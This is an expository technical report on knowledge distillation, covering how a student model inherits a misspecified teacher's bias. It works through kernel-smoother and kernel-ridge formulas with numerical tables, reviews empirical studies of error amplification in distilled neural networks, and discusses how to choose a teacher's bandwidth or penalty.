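# Learning from a misspecified teacher: how a student inherits the teacher's bias, and when iterative feedback removes it

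## Teacher, student and bias: what has to be known first

In machine learning, a student is a model that learns with the help of another model, its teacher, and is then used in its place. The student usually learns by distillation, which means it is trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs instead of measured labels. Distillation is widely used, and *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) describes it as an important component in the training of DeepSeek's large language model. But the teacher is itself a fitted model, and if its form or settings keep it from following the truth, its outputs are systematically wrong. A student that reproduces those outputs faithfully also reproduces the error. For regression with simple teachers, there are exact answers to how large the inherited error is and whether using the same teacher differently can remove it, but for neural networks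 the evidence is mostly experimental.

In this report, the teacher is always a fitted model, which can be wrong. Much of the theoretical literature instead uses "teacher" for the true process that generated the data.

### Why anyone trains on a teacher's outputs

The oldest motive for training a student to imitate a teacher is legibility. In 1996 Breiman and Shang introduced the "born-again tree", a single decision tree that approximates the predictions of a whole ensemble of trees. A person can read one tree from top to bottom, but not hundreds. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) also searches for a simpler classifier that reproduces the ensemble faithfully.

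Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles into small, fast models for devices with little computing power, such as hearing aids. As Ba and Caruana explain in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013), one passes unlabelled inputs through the large model, records its scores, and trains the small model on those scores. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its present name, distillation. They trained the student on "soft" targets, the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every class, rather than "hard" targets, which give only the winning class. In their speech recognition test, averaging ten networks raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single student trained on the averaged outputs reached 60.8%. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when it learned from labels alone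 and 74 when it also had to match a larger network, which itself made 67.

Copying a teacher can work very well. Labels are noisy, and a good teacher averages some of the noise away, so its outputs can be better training data than the labels. But as Ba and Caruana note in passing, a student that mimics its teacher perfectly also makes the teacher's mistakes.

A third motive is that labels may be missing where the student will be used. Suppose one hospital has scans with confirmed diagnoses and a second has only scans. A teacher trained at the first can supply provisional labels at the second. If the patients differ between the two, the teacher has to label kinds of scans that were rare in its training data.

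### The regression problem

Write f₀(x) for the true function, the average label at input x. Every observed label is the true value plus noise:

yᵢ = f₀(xᵢ) + wᵢ, for i = 1, …, n,

where the noise wᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². These n labelled pairs are the source data. The target data are m further inputs x̃₁, …, x̃ₘ without labels, and the student has to predict well on them. Source and target inputs may follow different distributions while f₀ stays the same, a situation known as covariate shift.

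The teacher class is the set of functions that the teacher's fitting procedure can return, such as all sums of eight shallow trees. The student has its own class, and usually a penalty Pen(f) that is larger for more complicated functions. The two classes can differ greatly. The student might be a linear formula in a few variables, chosen so that people can read it, or a flexible network that can represent far more functions than the teacher can.

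For judging a student, f₀ itself is often an unfair yardstick, since a straight line will never match a curve. Yamamoto and Wainwright therefore compare with the oracle student, the best penalised student that one could fit if the true target risk were known. For squared loss the oracle student f† is the member of the student class that minimises

½ Σⱼ (f(x̃ⱼ) − f₀(x̃ⱼ))² + Pen(f).

Nobody can compute f† in practice, because f₀ is unknown at the target inputs. But f† is useful for separating two sources of the student's error. The gap between f₀ and f† comes from the student's class and penalty, so a better teacher would not close it. The gap between f† and the student actually obtained comes from the teaching.

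Copying, or soft matching (SM), replaces the unknown f₀(x̃ⱼ) in this expression with the teacher's prediction at x̃ⱼ, so the teacher's systematic error enters the student's objective. The main alternative, residual feedback or residual-as-teacher (RaT), repeatedly refits the teacher to the student's residuals (the student's predictions minus the labels) and uses the estimated error to update the student.

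### Bias and variance

Imagine drawing the source data afresh many times and refitting the teacher each time. The fitted curves would scatter around an average curve. The scatter is the teacher's variance, and the distance from the average curve to f₀ is its bias. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression*, give the standard decomposition. The expected squared error on a new labelled example is

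bias² + variance + σ²,

with the first two terms averaged over inputs, and the last is noise that no method can predict.

More source labels reduce the teacher's variance, but they reduce its bias only if the teacher also becomes more flexible as the labels accumulate. A teacher is misspecified if its class, bandwidth or penalty keeps it from fitting f₀ even with unlimited data. Bias on a finite sample does not by itself make a teacher misspecified, since every sensible smoother has some bias because a little can greatly reduce variance. Extra unlabelled target inputs let the student match the teacher more closely, but they do not reduce the teacher's bias because they contain no information about f₀.

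### Where a teacher's bias comes from

The teacher's class can be too small to contain f₀. A ReLU unit outputs zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. With a single input variable, a network with one hidden layer of ten such units produces a line with at most ten bends, so it cannot follow an f₀ that swings up and down fifteen times. Boosted trees, which add up small decision trees fitted one after another, produce flat steps with edges parallel to the input axes, so they turn a diagonal boundary into a staircase. Eight rounds of depth-two trees allow at most 24 jumps along one variable. Yamamoto and Wainwright use both kinds of model as deliberately biased teachers for a student with 128 hidden units. Larger networks can also be biased, since deep networks tend to favour the slowly varying parts of a function over the rapidly varying ones.

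The usual source of bias in a kernel smoother is its bandwidth h. The smoother predicts at x by averaging the labels of nearby inputs, and h sets how near they must be. Suppose f₀(x) = x², with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the teacher averages all labels in a window of width h centred on x. Where the whole window fits between 0 and 1, the teacher's average prediction is x² + h²/12, however many labels the window contains. At h = 0.6 the prediction is too high by 0.03 on average, and halving the bandwidth cuts that to 0.0075. At the edge x = 1, half the window is empty, and with h = 0.6 the average prediction is about 0.73 instead of 1, an error nine times as large as in the middle.

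Tibshirani and Wasserman show that, for functions with bounded second derivatives, the bias is generally of order h² in the interior and of order h near the boundary. Bias also arises wherever f₀ slopes and the density of inputs changes. Both effects matter more under covariate shift, because target inputs may be concentrated where source inputs become sparse. Kernel smoothers also round off every jump in f₀, though unlike trees they have no preferred direction. Cornillon, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011) point out in *Recursive Bias Estimation for multivariate regression smoothers* that the number of examples within a distance ε of a point falls like εᵈ in d dimensions, so with many input variables the smoother has to average over wider neighbourhoods, which increases its bias.

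A penalty can cause similar bias even when the model class is rich enough to contain the truth. A smoothing spline minimises the squared error plus λ times the curve's total squared curvature. As λ goes to zero, the curve passes through every data point, and as λ goes to infinity, it becomes a straight line (Shalizi 2024, *Splines*). In between, a larger λ means less variance and more bias. For the estimate to approach the truth, λ has to go to zero as the data grow, and so does the bandwidth h in a kernel smoother. If a teacher's λ or h stays fixed instead, its bias remains however much data it is trained on.

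These causes can occur together. The third biased teacher in Yamamoto and Wainwright's illustration is a penalised kernel method with a bandwidth of 0.5 and a penalty of 3. Tibshirani and Wasserman say that the practical effect of such a combination is poorly understood. Knowing which cause dominates still helps, because a penalty usually only weakens a pattern in the output, whereas a class that is too small can lose it altogether.

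### Linear smoothers and the shrinkage factor

Linear smoothers are a large family of teachers whose bias follows from a matrix calculation. A linear smoother's predictions are a fixed matrix times the vector of labels. The matrix may depend on the inputs and the tuning parameter, but not on the labels. Nearest-neighbour averages, kernel smoothers, local polynomials, smoothing splines and kernel ridge regression are all linear smoothers once their settings are fixed. Their predictions are linear in the labels, but the fitted curve can be nonlinear in the inputs. Tree ensembles and neural networks generally fall outside the family because the labels help determine where a tree splits or what a hidden unit responds to.

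Let S be the matrix that turns the n source labels into n fitted values. Noise averages to zero, so the average fit is Sf₀, with f₀ standing for the vector of true values at the source inputs, and the bias is

Sf₀ − f₀ = (S − I)f₀,

where I is the identity matrix. Cornillon and colleagues start from this formula, with a single tuning parameter standing for the bandwidth, the span of a running mean or the weight of a penalty.

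Kernel ridge regression makes the formula especially transparent. "Kernel" here means a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, which is a different use of the word from the weighting function of a kernel smoother. The teacher minimises the average squared error plus λ‖g‖², where the norm ‖g‖ is large for functions that vary quickly. Let K be the n × n matrix of similarities between source inputs. The solution has the smoothing matrix

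S = K(K + nλI)⁻¹.

Now split the true values into components along the eigenvectors of K/n. These are patterns over the inputs that the smoother rescales without mixing them. If a component has eigenvalue s, then K multiplies it by ns, and S multiplies it by ns/(ns + nλ). The n cancels and leaves the shrinkage factor

t = s/(s + λ).

On average, the teacher reproduces a share t of that component and loses the remaining 1 − t. Broad, slow patterns tend to have large eigenvalues. For example, with a Gaussian kernel and inputs spread evenly around a circle, the patterns are sine and cosine waves, and s falls rapidly with frequency. A strong penalty therefore removes fine detail first.

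The running example has a penalty of λ = 1 and two components, A with s = 1 and B with s = 0.1. A could represent a slow seasonal swing in some measurement, and B a faster ripple on top of it.

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel eigenvalue s | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share reproduced, t = s/(s + 1) | 50% | 9.1% |
| Share missing, 1 − t | 50% | 90.9% |
| Share of the noise variance let through, t² | 25% | 0.8% |

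The last row shows the benefit of the penalty. The teacher is very steady on B because it hardly responds to B at all. Rescaling can't repair its output, since doubling every prediction would restore A in full but leave B at 18% of its true size. The factors add up to 0.59 out of a possible 2. This sum is the effective degrees of freedom (the trace of S), a measure of the teacher's flexibility.

A least-squares fit on a fixed set of features is also a linear smoother, but its factors are all 1 or 0, so it either keeps a component whole or drops it. A factor of 9.1% and a factor of zero look much alike in a plot of the teacher's predictions, but a feedback loop can recover the component only if the factor is not zero.

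The scale of λ can mislead anyone who puts real numbers into the formula. Yamamoto and Wainwright multiply the penalty by n, as above, whereas Tibshirani and Wasserman write K + λI. A constant λ in the second convention equals λ/n in the first, so the penalty weakens and its bias shrinks as data accumulate. In the first convention, a constant λ means a constant bias. Software packages differ here, so it is worth checking the convention before calling a teacher misspecified.

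The other is that t is exact only when s comes from the source sample's own similarity matrix. If s describes the kernel over the whole population of inputs, the same form holds approximately, as *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (2024) notes, with an effective penalty κ in place of λ. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) calls the resulting share the "learnability" of a component: near 0 when s is far below κ, near 1 when s is far above it. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) gives the equation for κ, which in the notation used here is

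Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ) + nλ/κ = n.

Because the sum is positive, κ is always larger than λ, so a teacher with few labels shrinks more than its nominal penalty alone would produce. κ falls towards λ as n grows with λ held fixed. The derivation assumes that the components behave like independent Gaussian variables. No realistic data set meets that condition, so κ is an approximation. In the running example, λ = 1 can be read as the effective penalty.

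## Working out what a copying student will inherit

When the teacher is a linear smoother and the student is a kernel method, the inherited error follows from a product of matrices. Let T be the m × n matrix that turns the n source labels y into the teacher's predictions Ty at the m target inputs. It plays the part of the smoothing matrix S, except that it predicts at the target inputs. The copying student minimises

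½ Σⱼ (f(x̃ⱼ) − (Ty)ⱼ)² + Pen(f).

Now let the student use kernel ridge regression with Pen(f) = ½mγ‖f‖², and let K̃ be the m × m matrix of similarities between target inputs. Yamamoto and Wainwright show that the student's prediction at any input x is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the target inputs, with weights

θ̂ = (K̃ + mγI)⁻¹Ty.

Multiplying by K̃ gives the student's predictions at the target inputs, K̃(K̃ + mγI)⁻¹Ty. The student smooths labels that the teacher has already smoothed. Since the labels enter only through T, the student cannot recover anything T has removed.

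### Two biases that add

Write f̃₀ for the true values at the target inputs. On average over the label noise, the teacher predicts Tf₀ there, and the part of the truth that the student misses is

f̃₀ − K̃(K̃ + mγI)⁻¹Tf₀ = (f̃₀ − Tf₀) + mγ(K̃ + mγI)⁻¹Tf₀.

The term f̃₀ − Tf₀, which Yamamoto and Wainwright call shift bias, is the teacher's own bias at the target inputs. The other term, which they call ridge bias, is the amount the student's penalty subtracts from the teacher's average prediction. The name "shift bias" is slightly misleading, because a teacher with a positive λ has this bias even if source and target inputs follow the same distribution. The student's expected squared error is the mean square of the whole vector plus a variance term, (σ²/m)‖K̃(K̃ + mγI)⁻¹T‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

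The two biases cannot offset each other if the source and target inputs share the same eigenvectors (the commuting case). Each component then has an eigenvalue s on the source inputs and an eigenvalue s̃ on the target inputs. The teacher reproduces the share t = s/(s + λ), and the student reproduces the share u = s̃/(s̃ + γ) of what the teacher supplies. The student therefore keeps tu and misses

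1 − tu = (1 − t) + t(1 − u).

Both terms are at least zero because t and u lie between 0 and 1. Tuning γ can reduce the student's contribution to zero, but the missing share never falls below 1 − t. Yamamoto and Wainwright use this fact to prove that copying a teacher with a fixed penalty leaves a constant error where residual feedback does not.

In the running example (λ = 1), suppose the eigenvalues of A and B are 1 and 0.1 on both source and target inputs. With γ = 0, the student keeps 50% of A and 9.1% of B, as the teacher does. With γ = 0.1, it keeps about 45% of A and 4.5% of B.

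| With γ = 0.1 | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the teacher, 1 − t | 50% | 90.9% |
| Removed by the student's penalty, t(1 − u) | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Missing from the copying student | 54.5% | 95.5% |
| Kept by the copying student, tu | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| Kept by the same student with true target labels, u | 90.9% | 50% |

The last row shows that little of the damage comes from the student. If it were trained on real labels at the target inputs, the same student would keep most of A and half of B.

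Outside the commuting case, the teacher's and student's biases can partly cancel, but only by luck. In the window-average example from the previous section, f₀(x) = x² and the window width is 0.6. At x = 0.5 the true value is 0.25 and the teacher predicts 0.28 on average, so a student penalty that shrank every prediction by about a tenth would correct the error there. At x = 1 the true value is 1 and the teacher predicts 0.73 on average, so the same shrinkage would increase the error.

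Adding target inputs changes none of these percentages. The eigenvalues of K̃ and the penalty mγ both grow in proportion to m, so m cancels from u just as n cancelled from t. The extra inputs also don't average away the noise in the teacher's fit, because all the teacher's predictions come from the same n labels.

### Other students and classifiers

Yamamoto and Wainwright also prove a bound for students that are not kernel methods. It requires the oracle objective to be convex in the student's predictions, which holds for a linear formula with a standard penalty but not, in general, for a neural network. For squared loss, the copying student f̂ and the oracle student f† satisfy

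‖f̂ − f†‖² ≤ ⟨f̂ − f†, Ty − f̃₀⟩,

where the norm and the inner product are averages over the target inputs. The vector Ty − f̃₀ is the teacher's actual error, noise included. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the student's root-mean-square distance from the oracle student is at most the teacher's root-mean-square error on the target inputs. The bound holds for nonlinear teachers too, with their predictions in place of Ty.

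The inner product also shows which teacher errors matter. If the student is an unpenalised straight line, f̂ − f† is exactly the straight line that best fits the teacher's error. When the teacher is 0.03 too high everywhere, the student inherits the full 0.03. If the teacher instead misses a fast ripple, the student inherits almost none of that error, because a straight line could not have followed the ripple anyway. The same teacher can still harm a more flexible student that could have followed it.

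Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PCoreSet*, give a formal statement for classifiers that learn from a teacher's class probabilities. They noticed that the predictions of vision-language models (networks that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions) form clusters and leave other combinations of probabilities unused. Suppose every teacher prediction lies within a distance rₖ of one of K cluster centres μₖ. The student's training loss puts weight a on the true label and 1 − a on the teacher, and its prediction ends up within ε of the corresponding blend of the two. Then every student prediction lies within (1 − a)rₖ + ε of a centre

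a·(true label) + (1 − a)μₖ.

For example, if a teacher cluster gives the correct class a probability of 0.2, the corresponding student cluster is near 0.6 with a = 0.5 and stays at 0.2 with a = 0. The result assumes that the student ends up near the blend, rather than deriving this from the training procedure. The assumption is doubtful for unlabelled inputs, because only the teacher's term acts on them and a is in effect zero. Kang and colleagues tested the prediction with one labelled image per class, and the distilled student was closer to the predicted centres than a student trained on the labels alone. They regard the clustering as useful prior knowledge, and the proposition does not imply that the clusters are wrong. It establishes that the student's predictions take on the teacher's structure, whether that structure is good or bad.

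### When copying still wins

A student that reproduces noisy labels exactly has an expected squared error of σ² at those inputs, while one that reproduces a teacher exactly has an error equal to the teacher's squared bias plus its variance. Copying the teacher is better, despite the inherited bias, whenever that sum is smaller than σ².

Suppose the running example's kernel has only components A and B, each with a root-mean-square size of 1. With λ = 1, the squared bias is 0.50² + 0.909², or about 1.08, and the variance is only 0.26σ²/n. With many labels, copying therefore beats memorising the labels only if they are very noisy, with σ² above about 1.08. With λ = 0.01, the squared bias drops to 0.008 and the variance rises to 1.8σ²/n. Copying then beats memorising unless the labels are almost free of noise. This comparison somewhat favours copying, since a student with a well-chosen penalty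 of its own could also average out noise. Copying helps most when the student has no good way of smoothing or has no labels.

Neural networks show the same trade-off. Yamamoto and Wainwright trained classifiers to recognize ten kinds of object in ordinary photographs, then applied them to corrupted versions. With mild corruption, copying had a slightly lower loss than residual feedback. As the corruption increased, copying came to have the higher loss, and the gap was larger with the more biased teacher.

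In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) deliberately mislabelled part of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. A student with the same architecture as its teacher then beat the teacher by 3%. The teacher had fitted the wrong labels poorly, and the student fitted them even more poorly, which helped. In a separate test, copying helped when the teacher had fitted the whole training set and hurt when it had fitted only half. They conclude that whether the extra smoothing is useful depends partly on the teacher's accuracy on its training data.

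### Measuring the teacher's bias

Since f₀ is unknown, a practitioner has to estimate f̃₀ − Tf₀ from labels that the teacher has not seen, because a large network can fit nearly all its training labels and still be wrong on other examples. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, held out 20% of the training set for this purpose. On data with rare classes, they held out a fixed number of examples per class, or half the class if it was too small. They then fitted a preliminary teacher to the remaining data and recorded its performance on each class.

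Averaging a teacher's error over all inputs can hide errors of opposite sign. When the teacher is a window average of x² with width 0.6, it is 0.03 too high in the middle and 0.27 too low at the right-hand edge. The positive and negative errors nearly cancel, so the mean error over inputs between 0 and 1 is only −0.009. The held-out errors (prediction minus label) therefore need to be averaged separately within regions of the input space, or within classes and subgroups. Mean squared error avoids the cancellation, but it mixes bias with label noise and doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low.

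Each group also needs enough held-out examples to detect a bias. If the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean error of 100 examples has a standard error of 0.03, which is too large to reliably detect a bias of 0.03. About 900 examples would reduce the standard error to 0.01. Finer groups locate a bias more precisely but need more labels, so it seems sensible to start with the groups that matter most for the student's use, including sparse regions and the edges of the data.

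A mean error in one group still combines the teacher's bias with the random error of a single fit. Refitting the teacher on fresh source samples and measuring its error on the same held-out group each time separates the two. Suppose five refits give mean errors of −0.22, −0.31, −0.27, −0.25 and −0.30 near the edge. Their average is −0.27 with a standard error of about 0.02, so the teacher is clearly biased there. If another region gives 0.08, −0.06, 0.05, −0.09 and 0.04, the average is close to zero and the problem is variance, which more source labels would reduce. The five fits share the same held-out labels, though, so refitting does not reduce the noise in those labels. If fresh samples are not available, the source data can be split into separate parts instead. Each part has fewer labels, so the scatter will be larger than for the full teacher, and the bias may be too.

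Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, offer a procedure for classifiers. They trained five teachers and five students from different random starting weights and computed each class's accuracy relative to the model's overall accuracy. For each class they applied Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. They used a ResNet-50 network as teacher and a smaller ResNet-18 as student on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs. Between 77 and 190 classes differed significantly between distilled students and students trained on labels alone, as distillation temperature rose from 2 to 5. (A higher temperature makes the teacher's probabilities more even.) At the 5% threshold, chance would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes, so 77 is weak evidence of a systematic effect, while 190 is hard to attribute to chance. Varying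 the starting weights also captures only the randomness of training. A chance feature of the source sample would recur in all five fits and look like bias, so fresh samples are better where they are available.

Under covariate shift, each group's error needs to be weighted by the group's share of the target inputs. If a region where the teacher is off by 0.2 holds 5% of the source inputs, it adds 0.002 to the average squared error on the source. If the same region holds half of the target inputs, it adds 0.02 to the error on the target. Where the target has inputs but the source has no labels, this method gives no estimate, and only new labels can supply one.

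If the teacher is linear, another check is possible without labels. One can pick a plausible function, such as a wave of the frequency the student has to learn, compute its values at the source inputs, and multiply them by T. The result shows how much of the pattern the teacher passes on. Applying the student's smoothing matrix to that result shows what the copying student would keep.

### When students amplify the errors

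A copying student can end up worse than its teacher. In the running example with γ = 0.1, the missing share of A grows from 50% to 54.5%. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models trained by gradient descent and stopped early. After training time τ, such a model has learned a share 1 − e^(−sτ) of a component with eigenvalue s. A student that copies it ends up with this share multiplied by its own.

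If A and B have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1, and teacher and student each train for τ = 1, the teacher learns 63% of A and 9.5% of B, and the student learns 40% of A and 0.9% of B. A model trained directly on the labels and stopped at 40% of A would have learned 5.0% of B. Copying therefore favours the broad patterns more than stopping earlier would.

Their experiments tested for a related effect in neural networks, using more than 20 combinations of model and task. For each example, they compared the probabilities that teacher and student gave to the teacher's top class. In the image tasks, when the teacher's probability was low, the student's was often even lower. In most of the language tasks, when the teacher's probability was high, the student's was even higher. The pattern appeared even when teacher and student had identical architectures, so limited student capacity cannot fully explain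 it. The exceptions were mainly in language tasks where the architectures differed. This exaggeration is not always harmful, as the experiment with wrong labels shows.

Distillation does harm where the teacher is confidently wrong. Lukasik and colleagues had found signs of this two years earlier by comparing distilled students with identical networks trained on labels alone. On ImageNet, with ResNet-34 as both teacher and student, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered it by 2.6 points on the ten worst classes. Accuracy on the worst classes fell for all six combinations of teacher and student size, by 0.4 to 3.8 points. In a version of CIFAR-100 with many rare classes, average accuracy rose from 43.2% to 45.4% while accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 2.3% to 0.9%. Lukasik and colleagues also sorted the classes into ten groups by teacher accuracy.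 In five of the groups, the teacher gave a wrong class more probability than the right one, on average, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher.

The effect also appeared across groups of people when random forests were used to predict income from census data. Distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. On the standard CIFAR-100, by contrast, the worst class gained 3.3 points. Accuracy also improved throughout on a ten-class dataset with rare classes, so rarity alone does not predict harm.

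Lukasik and colleagues then used their held-out measurements to rely less on the teacher in classes where it did badly. In the version of CIFAR-100 with rare classes, this raised average accuracy to 48.6% and accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.2%. On ordinary CIFAR-100, shuffling the weights among the classes made the results worse, which suggests that the class-by-class measurements were informative. But on an ImageNet version with rare classes, accuracy on the 100 worst classes remained lower than that of a student trained on labels alone. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Can Students Beyond the Teacher?*, also trace the student's weakness to errors inherited from the teacher, and propose filtering out and correcting the teacher's wrong predictions.

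Later work mostly confirms that errors pass to students, but the results are less uniform. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. As controls for the distilled students, they used networks that had learned independently and students whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. Where distillation made a student measurably more like its teacher, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's wrong predictions than on its right ones. This imbalance grew as the student relied more on the teacher.

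Part of this may be a ceiling effect. Two accurate networks already agree on most of the inputs that the teacher gets right, so agreement has more room to rise on the inputs it gets wrong. The finding is good evidence that errors transfer, but it does not by itself show that the student makes more errors in total. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that the uninformative teacher often produced the largest gains in accuracy, so better accuracy after distillation does not prove that the student has learned much from its teacher.

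Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. They measured the gap between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on hard examples, where the shortcut fails. Smaller students often had a wider gap than their teachers, and a stronger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest students under standard training, moving to a larger teacher widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1. Students close to their teachers in size did better. Compared with training the same students without a teacher, distillation mainly improved accuracy on ordinary data and left accuracy on the hard examples almost unchanged, so a wider gap in that comparison does not mean the student became worse on the hard examples. Students also got some examples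 right that their teachers got wrong.

Temperature can also change the outcome. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that raising it moderately made students' predictions fairer across demographic groups, sometimes fairer than the teacher's, but the improvement did not hold at temperatures of 20 and above. In their ImageNet tests, higher temperatures also brought the students' accuracy on each class closer to the teacher's. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures made students less like their teachers. The studies measured different things, and two models can have the same accuracy on a class but misclassify different images. A check for amplification therefore needs to measure both the error rate in each group and the share of the teacher's individual mistakes that the student repeats, and compare them with the results for a student trained without the teacher.

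## Choosing the teacher's capacity or bandwidth

Practitioners usually tune a smoother by cross-validation: they hold out each part of the labelled data in turn and keep the bandwidth or penalty that best predicts the held-out labels. This gives squared bias and variance equal weight, which suits a model that will make the final predictions but is less suitable for a teacher. A student that copies the teacher can smooth out the teacher's random wiggles but cannot restore a pattern the teacher has flattened. The teacher should therefore err towards too much flexibility. The theory mostly supports this, but only for students that do enough smoothing themselves.

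### A bandwidth example

A Gaussian kernel smoother weights the labels near x by a bell curve whose standard deviation is the bandwidth h. Suppose the true function is a wave, sin(ωx), the source inputs are dense and evenly spaced, and x is far from the edges. The average prediction is then the mean of sin(ω(x + u)), where u is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation h. In the expansion

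sin(ω(x + u)) = sin(ωx)cos(ωu) + cos(ωx)sin(ωu),

the factor sin(ωu) averages to zero and the factor cos(ωu) averages to exp(−ω²h²/2). The smoother therefore multiplies the wave by about

exp(−ω²h²/2).

To keep 90% of a wave, h can be at most about 7% of the wave's period.

A smaller bandwidth h makes predictions noisier. With n labels per unit of length, the variance of a prediction is about 0.28σ²/(nh), so halving h doubles it. The table applies both formulas to sin(5πx), which has a period of 0.4, with n = 200 and a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.5. The squared bias is an average over one period.

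| Bandwidth h | Share of the wave kept | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.025 | 93% | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| 0.05 | 73% | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 0.251 | 0.004 | 0.255 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.493 | 0.002 | 0.495 |

The teacher alone has its lowest error at a bandwidth h of about 0.026. Suppose a student copies the teacher at densely spaced target inputs, using a Gaussian smoother with bandwidth b. Applying both Gaussian smoothers is equivalent to applying one with bandwidth √(h² + b²). If h = 0.01, a student with b = 0.0245 brings the combined bandwidth to the best value and has an error of 0.017, less than half the teacher's. If h = 0.1, the combined bandwidth can't fall below 0.1, so the student can at best reproduce the teacher, with an error of 0.255.

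The noise falls in the first case because the student averages predictions that depend on different source labels. Adding unlabelled inputs stops helping once they are dense enough for that averaging.

Rescaling the predictions is a poor remedy for oversmoothing, even when the truth is a single wave. At h = 0.2, restoring the wave would require multiplying the predictions by about 139, which would raise their variance from 0.002 to about 34. A feedback loop can recover the wave gradually, but it takes more rounds when the teacher is smoother.

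All this assumes that the student smooths. A large network trained until it reproduces every teacher output behaves like a student with b = 0, so it also inherits the teacher's noise. For such a student, the best teacher bandwidth is the one that minimizes the teacher's own error. A straight-line student, at the other extreme, averages over the whole range of inputs, so a rough teacher adds little to its error. If some labels from the target distribution are available, one can tune the two models together by fitting a student to each candidate teacher and keeping the pair whose student has the lowest error on held-out labels.

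### Choosing a penalty without target labels

Under covariate shift there may be no target labels to test against, and cross-validation on the source can pick the wrong penalty. Wang (2024), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, gives a small example in which the true function is cos(2πx) − 1 on [0, 1]. Five sixths of the source inputs lie in the left half of the interval, and five sixths of the target inputs lie in the right half. Wang fitted kernel ridge regression to 250 noisy source labels, once with each of three penalties, and measured the error relative to the true function.

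| Penalty | Error on the source | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.0032 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 0.0128 | 0.046 | 0.100 |

Validation on source data would select the middle penalty, but the smallest penalty does better on the target. The middle penalty smooths too much in the right half, where labels are sparse.

Wang's method uses a teacher to choose among students instead of training them:

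1. Split the source data at random into two parts, for example in half.
2. On the first part, fit a set of candidate models whose penalties run from about 1/n to about 1, each perhaps twice the last.
3. On the second part, fit an "imputation model", which serves as the teacher, with a penalty of about 1/n. Use it to predict labels for the target inputs (pseudo-labels).
4. Keep the candidate whose predictions on the target inputs are closest to the pseudo-labels.

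The candidates learn only from real labels, so an error in the pseudo-labels does harm only if it changes which candidate wins. Wang bounds that harm. Let B be the root-mean-square bias of the pseudo-labels over the m target inputs, and J the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error of the chosen candidate on those inputs is at most

(error of the best candidate) + 2B + cV√(log(J/δ)/m),

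where c is a constant and V measures the noise in the pseudo-labels. The bias counts twice over, while the noise term contains a division by √m. This is why Wang sets the imputation penalty so low. The resulting model is too rough to be a good predictor, but it ranks the candidates well.

The discount on noise depends on how the noise is correlated across the target inputs. V is the size of the noise along the direction in which it is largest, where a direction is a pattern over the target inputs. If the noise at different inputs is roughly independent with standard deviation v, then V is about v and the last term shrinks as m grows. If the noise pushes all the predictions up or down together, V is about v√m and the term does not shrink. Undersmoothing mostly adds fine-grained noise, for which the term does shrink.

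Wang expresses the final error rate in terms of an effective sample size, the number of labelled target examples that would be as useful as the n source labels. If the target density is never more than ten times the source density, the effective sample size is at least n/10. If the kernel's eigenvalues on the target fall like j^(−2a), with a > ½, the squared error falls like the effective sample size to the power −2a/(2a + 1), apart from logarithmic factors and a term of order 1/m. When the ratio of target to source density has a known upper bound, no method can achieve a faster rate from the same labels, even if it knows the target distribution exactly.

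In simulations, a 16-fold increase in source labels, from 2,000 to 32,000, cut the error about 5.1-fold with Wang's method and 3.8-fold with ordinary validation on source data. Selection with the true, noiseless target values did about as well as Wang's method. These runs used only one rule for the imputation penalty, so they do not test the advice to undersmooth. Weill and Wang (2026) tested that advice in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, using an extension of the method to yes-or-no outcomes and counts. They found that the imputation model had to be undersmoothed, but that its exact penalty hardly mattered within the undersmoothed range. Their rule is to extend the grid of candidate penalties about one order of magnitude below the range that looks sensible on source data, and to give the imputation model the smallest penalty on the grid. For classification,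 they use the predicted probabilities as pseudo-labels because rounding them to 0 or 1 would add bias.

Both guarantees assume that the kernel's function class contains the true function, so the only bias is the kind that a smaller penalty removes. If the class doesn't contain the true function, 2B stays positive however small the penalty is.

### When copying alone beats the teacher

A student that learns only from a weaker teacher's labels sometimes outperforms that teacher. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation, a name that comes from experiments in which the language model GPT-4 learned from labels produced by the much smaller GPT-2. Theoretical work on simpler models has since established which part of the teacher's error such a student removes.

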